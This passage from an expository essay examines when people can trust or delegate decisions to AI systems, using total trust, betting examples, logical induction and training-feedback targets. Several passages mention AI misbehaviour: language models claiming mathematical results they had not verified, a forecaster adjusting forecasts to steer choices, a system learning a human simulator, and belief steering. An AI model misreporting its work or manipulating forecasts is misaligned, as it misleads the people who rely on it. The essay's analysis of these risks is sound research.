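Dorst and colleagues also show that a person totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy, including the Brier score. These measures compare estimates with the truth, so predicting her credence accurately is not enough for total trust.

### A bet with two possible states

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI systems and illustrates it with a small example. The world is in state a or state b, and a person has a credence of 0.5 in each. An AI agent's credence in state a is 0.8 if a is the actual state and 0.1 if b is. One bet pays 1 in state a and −1 in state b, and the other pays the reverse.

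If the person chooses for herself, she expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 from either bet. In state a, the agent expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the first bet and −0.6 from the second, so it takes the first and wins. In state b, it expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from the first bet and 0.8 from the second, so it takes the second and wins. The person does not know which bet it will take, but she knows it will win. Her expected payoff from delegating is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

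The example also shows how much different credence targets would be worth to her. The last three agents in the table, added to the original example, each predict her credence perfectly, either as it is now or as it would be after deliberation.

| Agent | Its credence in a, if a is actual | Its credence in a, if b is actual | Expected payoff from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent of Herrmann and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
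| Copies the person's present credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicts deliberation that leans towards the truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Predicts deliberation that leans the wrong way | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 |

The copying agent has no reason to prefer either bet, so delegating to it adds nothing. The last agent has the same credences as one that Dorst and colleagues call an anti-expert, and it loses every time. If the person knew this, she could win every time by taking the opposite bet. But she may wrongly believe that her deliberation leans towards the truth. Total trust concerns her own expectations, which can be wrong, so she might delegate expecting to gain 1 and instead lose 1.

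An agent's choice in these even bets depends only on which state it thinks more likely, but in other bets it also depends on how confident the agent is. Suppose a bet pays 1 in state a and −3 in state b, so it is worth taking only if the agent's credence in a is above 0.75. The agent whose credence never exceeds 0.6 always declines and earns nothing. Herrmann and colleagues' agent accepts in state a and declines in state b, for an expected payoff of 0.5.

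Real deliberation leads people to the truth only some of the time. Suppose it leaves the person 80% confident of the actual state in 70% of cases, and 80% confident of the other state in the remaining 30%. An agent that predicts her conclusions wins 70% of even bets, for an average payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should let it choose. But it will also accept the bet that can lose 3 whenever its credence in a is 0.8. Because it is right in only 70% of those cases, she loses an average of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 on each such bet. Total trust would require the conclusions she holds with 80% confidence to be right at least 80% of the time.

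In the debate experiments of Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 57.6% of the time. An agent that predicted verdicts like theirs and bet on them at even odds would gain an average of 0.576 − 0.424 ≈ 0.15 per unit staked. It could lose money on bets that require higher accuracy than the judges' to break even.

### Why she need not copy the expert

An older and stricter condition, called Reflection, requires a person who learns an expert's exact credence to adopt it as her own. The agent of Herrmann and colleagues shows why this condition is too strict. Its credence in state a is 0.8 only when a is the actual state. A person who learns that its credence in a is 0.8 should therefore become certain of a, but Reflection requires her to adopt a credence of 0.8.

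The conflict arises because the agent is unsure of its own credences. In state a, it gives a probability of 0.2 to being in state b, where its credence in a would be 0.1. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert modest and prove that nobody can satisfy Reflection while thinking the expert might be modest. Total trust allows modesty because it only requires that, if the person learns that the expert's estimate is at least as high as some threshold, her own estimate is too.

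Most experts also deserve trust only on certain subjects. *Deference Done Better* extends the definition to cover this, and *Local Trust*, an essay based on that paper, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice. The figures below describe a user's beliefs about Alice's forecasts.

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
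| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing any forecast, the user puts the chance of rain at 40%. If he learns only that Alice's probability is at least 75%, his own becomes

(1/15 + 1/3 × 0.7) / (1/15 + 1/3) = 0.30/0.40 = 0.75,

which is just enough for total trust on the question of rain. But if he learns that she said exactly 75%, he should answer 70%, because she is slightly overconfident.

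Suppose someone offers a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it does not, so it is worth taking only if one's credence in rain is above 0.72. On his own, the user would refuse it and earn nothing. Alice would accept it when her forecast is 100% or 75%, and delegating to her would earn him $1.20 on average. If he heard her forecast and then decided for himself, he would accept only when she is certain of rain, and would earn about $1.87 on average. A person can therefore improve on an expert they totally trust, provided they know the expert's habits. They would usually learn an AI system's habits from its forecasts on questions that have resolved. A good record on the weather is no reason to trust the same forecaster about share prices in ten years, another case the essay mentions.

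### An agent with different goals

In the theorem of Dorst and colleagues, the expert's credences serve the person's own goals. Herrmann and colleagues consider an AI agent that has its own goals. They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to the agent only if it prefers every option that she would prefer if she knew its beliefs and goals. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough. They describe the condition for delegating every decision as near-perfect alignment, and conclude that handing over all decisions is rarely justified, even to a very capable system.

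Delegating a particular decision requires much less, but better information does not always make up for different goals. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and a person can take the contents or leave the box shut and get nothing. She earns (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 on average if she always opens it. Her agent can first look into a second box and learn one amount that the first box does not contain. However, the agent values the first box's contents at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability.

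If the agent had her values, it would earn her 2.33 on average. If it overvalues the contents by 4, it always opens the box, which makes no use of its information, and the average is again 2. If it undervalues them by 3, it opens the box only after finding the −5 in the other box, and the average is 1.83. Its overall average is 1.92, less than the 2 she earns alone, so she should keep the decision herself.

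An agent's access to better opportunities can make up for a difference in goals. In another example, a person and an agent have the same beliefs, and both open only boxes with a non-negative average value. The person faces one of three boxes and chooses whether to open it. The agent has the same choice, but its box may also be one of two better ones. If every box is equally likely, the person earns 0.67 on average and the agent earns 1.9, so she would gain from delegating even if the agent kept 1 for itself. Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent with more options may also have access to much worse ones.

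A forecasting system avoids part of this problem, because the person takes only its credences and makes the decision herself. A difference between its goals and hers then matters if the system adjusts its forecasts to bring about the choice it prefers, like the forecaster who lied about the bank loan.

### A market for unproved claims

A person who relies on what she would conclude after more thought treats her later self as the expert. Ordinary probability theory cannot explain why thinking should improve her credences, because it describes a perfect reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the evidence.

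*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about logic. We can't work out how an unseen coin landed just by thinking, but someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 has all the information she needs and lacks only the calculation. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Mathematicians are not perfect reasoners in this sense, and they often have a good deal of evidence for a conjecture before anyone has proved or refuted it.

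Garrabrant and colleagues propose a way to assign credences to such claims before anyone proves or refutes them. They treat the reasoner's credences as prices in a market:

1. Each claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 60 cents represents a credence of 0.6.
2. In the background, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements every day.
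3. Traders, which are computer programs, look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell.

The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. (Reasonably fast here means polynomial time, a standard measure of efficiency in computer science.)

Suppose the market price stays at 20 cents for shares in claims that some distant digit of pi is a 7. About one in ten of these claims is true, so a trader who sells one share in each makes 10 cents per share on average. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually price the shares at about 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Every claim's price must also settle in the long run, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.

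A logical inductor can also learn to believe claims long before the theorem prover reaches them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, to whom Srinivasa Ramanujan sent many results without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones whose proofs were far beyond him. A person might come to trust an AI system's unproved claims in the same way, if she can check enough of its other claims.

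The researchers prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. It simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that none can exploit the market. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It is useful as a theoretical model of a reasoner who improves by thinking. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a program that, while still searching for a proof, has to judge whether another program will cooperate with it.

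### Trust in one's later beliefs

A logical inductor's current credences roughly equal the credences it expects, on average, to have later. This is called the martingale property, and it is not enough for the inductor to trust its later credences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner who gives a claim a credence of 0.5 today and is certain that tomorrow her credence will be 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. Her expected credence tomorrow is 0.5, so she has the martingale property, but she regards her later self as an anti-expert.

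Logical inductors meet a stronger condition that rules this out. Roughly,

P_now(claim | P_later(claim) > p) ≥ p.

If a logical inductor learns that it will later give a claim a credence above 0.95, its present credence rises to at least 0.95, even if it had considered the claim unlikely. This is very close to total trust with the later self as the expert, but it applies to claims rather than to all quantities.

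In the exact theorem, the present self knows the later credence with slight imprecision, because some claims refer to that credence. Consider the claim "I will give this claim a credence below 0.5 tomorrow". If the reasoner learned that tomorrow's credence would be exactly 0.5, it would know the claim was false, and it should not defer. With slightly imprecise information, it cannot tell whether the credence will be below 0.5, so deferring is reasonable again. Forecasts that change the outcomes they describe are circular in the same way.

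This self-trust also covers claims that the theorem prover never settles. The price of each such claim converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and its shares never pay out. A logical inductor still trusts its later price for the claim over its present one, although no proof will ever show which was better. In this model, a reasoner can have good grounds for trusting further thought on a question even if it never finds out the answer.

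### The person and the AI as two reasoners

In 2026, Abram Demski and Anson Berns began to combine logical induction with total trust. They use one logical inductor to model human progress in science and philosophy, and another to model an AI system that improves over time. They ask when a person can justifiably trust the AI. They have translated the results of Dorst and colleagues into this setting to obtain a test of trustworthiness, and have checked specific AI designs against it. Demski has worked mainly on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

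Both the person and the AI in this model keep learning, which makes the model more realistic than the example with two fixed states. The person may be unsure about the questions on which she trains the AI. One of Demski's motives is to understand how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers.

The project is unfinished, and Demski has listed several gaps. The model uses a simple decision theory that does not account for what a person's choice reveals about earlier predictions of that choice. It also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast that causes the bank run it predicts. Finally, it covers only what developers should reward. A system trained on the right rewards may still learn something else that earns them equally well, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

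Demski and Berns have relied heavily on language models to develop the mathematics and to check it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They several times found large differences between what the models had claimed and what they had verified. When Demski released the working notes, he had not yet read the formal statements of the theorems and was still writing up the results by hand. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real people and AI systems. Real people depart from these assumptions. For example, they react too strongly to weak evidence, a habit that a logical inductor would eventually correct if a trader could exploit it.

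### Feedback from decided claims or from credences

The market model also makes it possible to compare the two targets as ways of teaching an AI system. A developer could pay the traders only when someone settles a claim, as the theorem prover does in logical induction. Or she could settle their accounts every day at the person's current credence. (The examples that follow are illustrations, not results from Demski and Berns's project.)

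Suppose an AI system sets prices for 1,000 claims about road safety, and people settle 400 of them within five years. If the system sets wrong prices for those 400, traders profit at its expense, and it learns to correct its prices. Shares in the other 600 never pay out. Two systems that agree about the 400 will have the same record, even if one gives the unsettled speed-limit claim a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.2.

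Logical connections between claims provide some indirect feedback. Suppose the lower speed limit could have saved lives only if drivers slowed down. If speed cameras show that they did not, the claim that it saved lives is false and its price must fall to 0. But if the cameras show that drivers did slow down, this connection allows any price from 0 to 1. The system can also generalise from settled claims that resemble the unsettled one, as Hardy might have done with Ramanujan's results. This helps only if the unsettled claims are similar to the settled ones, and people may have failed to settle them because they are different.

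The official's credences provide feedback every day on every claim. Suppose her credence that the speed limit saved lives is 0.5 today and will reach 0.6 after a month of reading. A trader who foresees this can buy a share from the AI system at 50 cents and sell it at 60 cents a month later. To avoid this loss, the system must raise its price to 60 cents now. It therefore learns to report the credences she will later hold, even on claims that nobody will ever settle. If she trusts her later beliefs over her present ones, as a logical inductor would, she has a reason to defer to a system that predicts them well.

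This kind of feedback also passes on the official's errors, as market making does. If the evidence supports 0.7 but her credence never rises above 0.6, a trader who buys shares at 60 cents never profits from a rise in price, so nothing corrects the system. A trader who could influence her could also profit through belief steering, by buying shares and then persuading her that the claim is true.

A developer could try to use settled claims to correct the official's credences. Suppose 70% of the settled claims she put at 0.6 turned out to be true. The system could then learn to answer 0.7 whenever she says 0.6, including on the speed limit, where the evidence happens to support 0.7. But she may make different mistakes about the claims that nobody settles. If the evidence on one of them supports 0.5 and she says 0.6, the same correction raises the answer to 0.7 and doubles the error.
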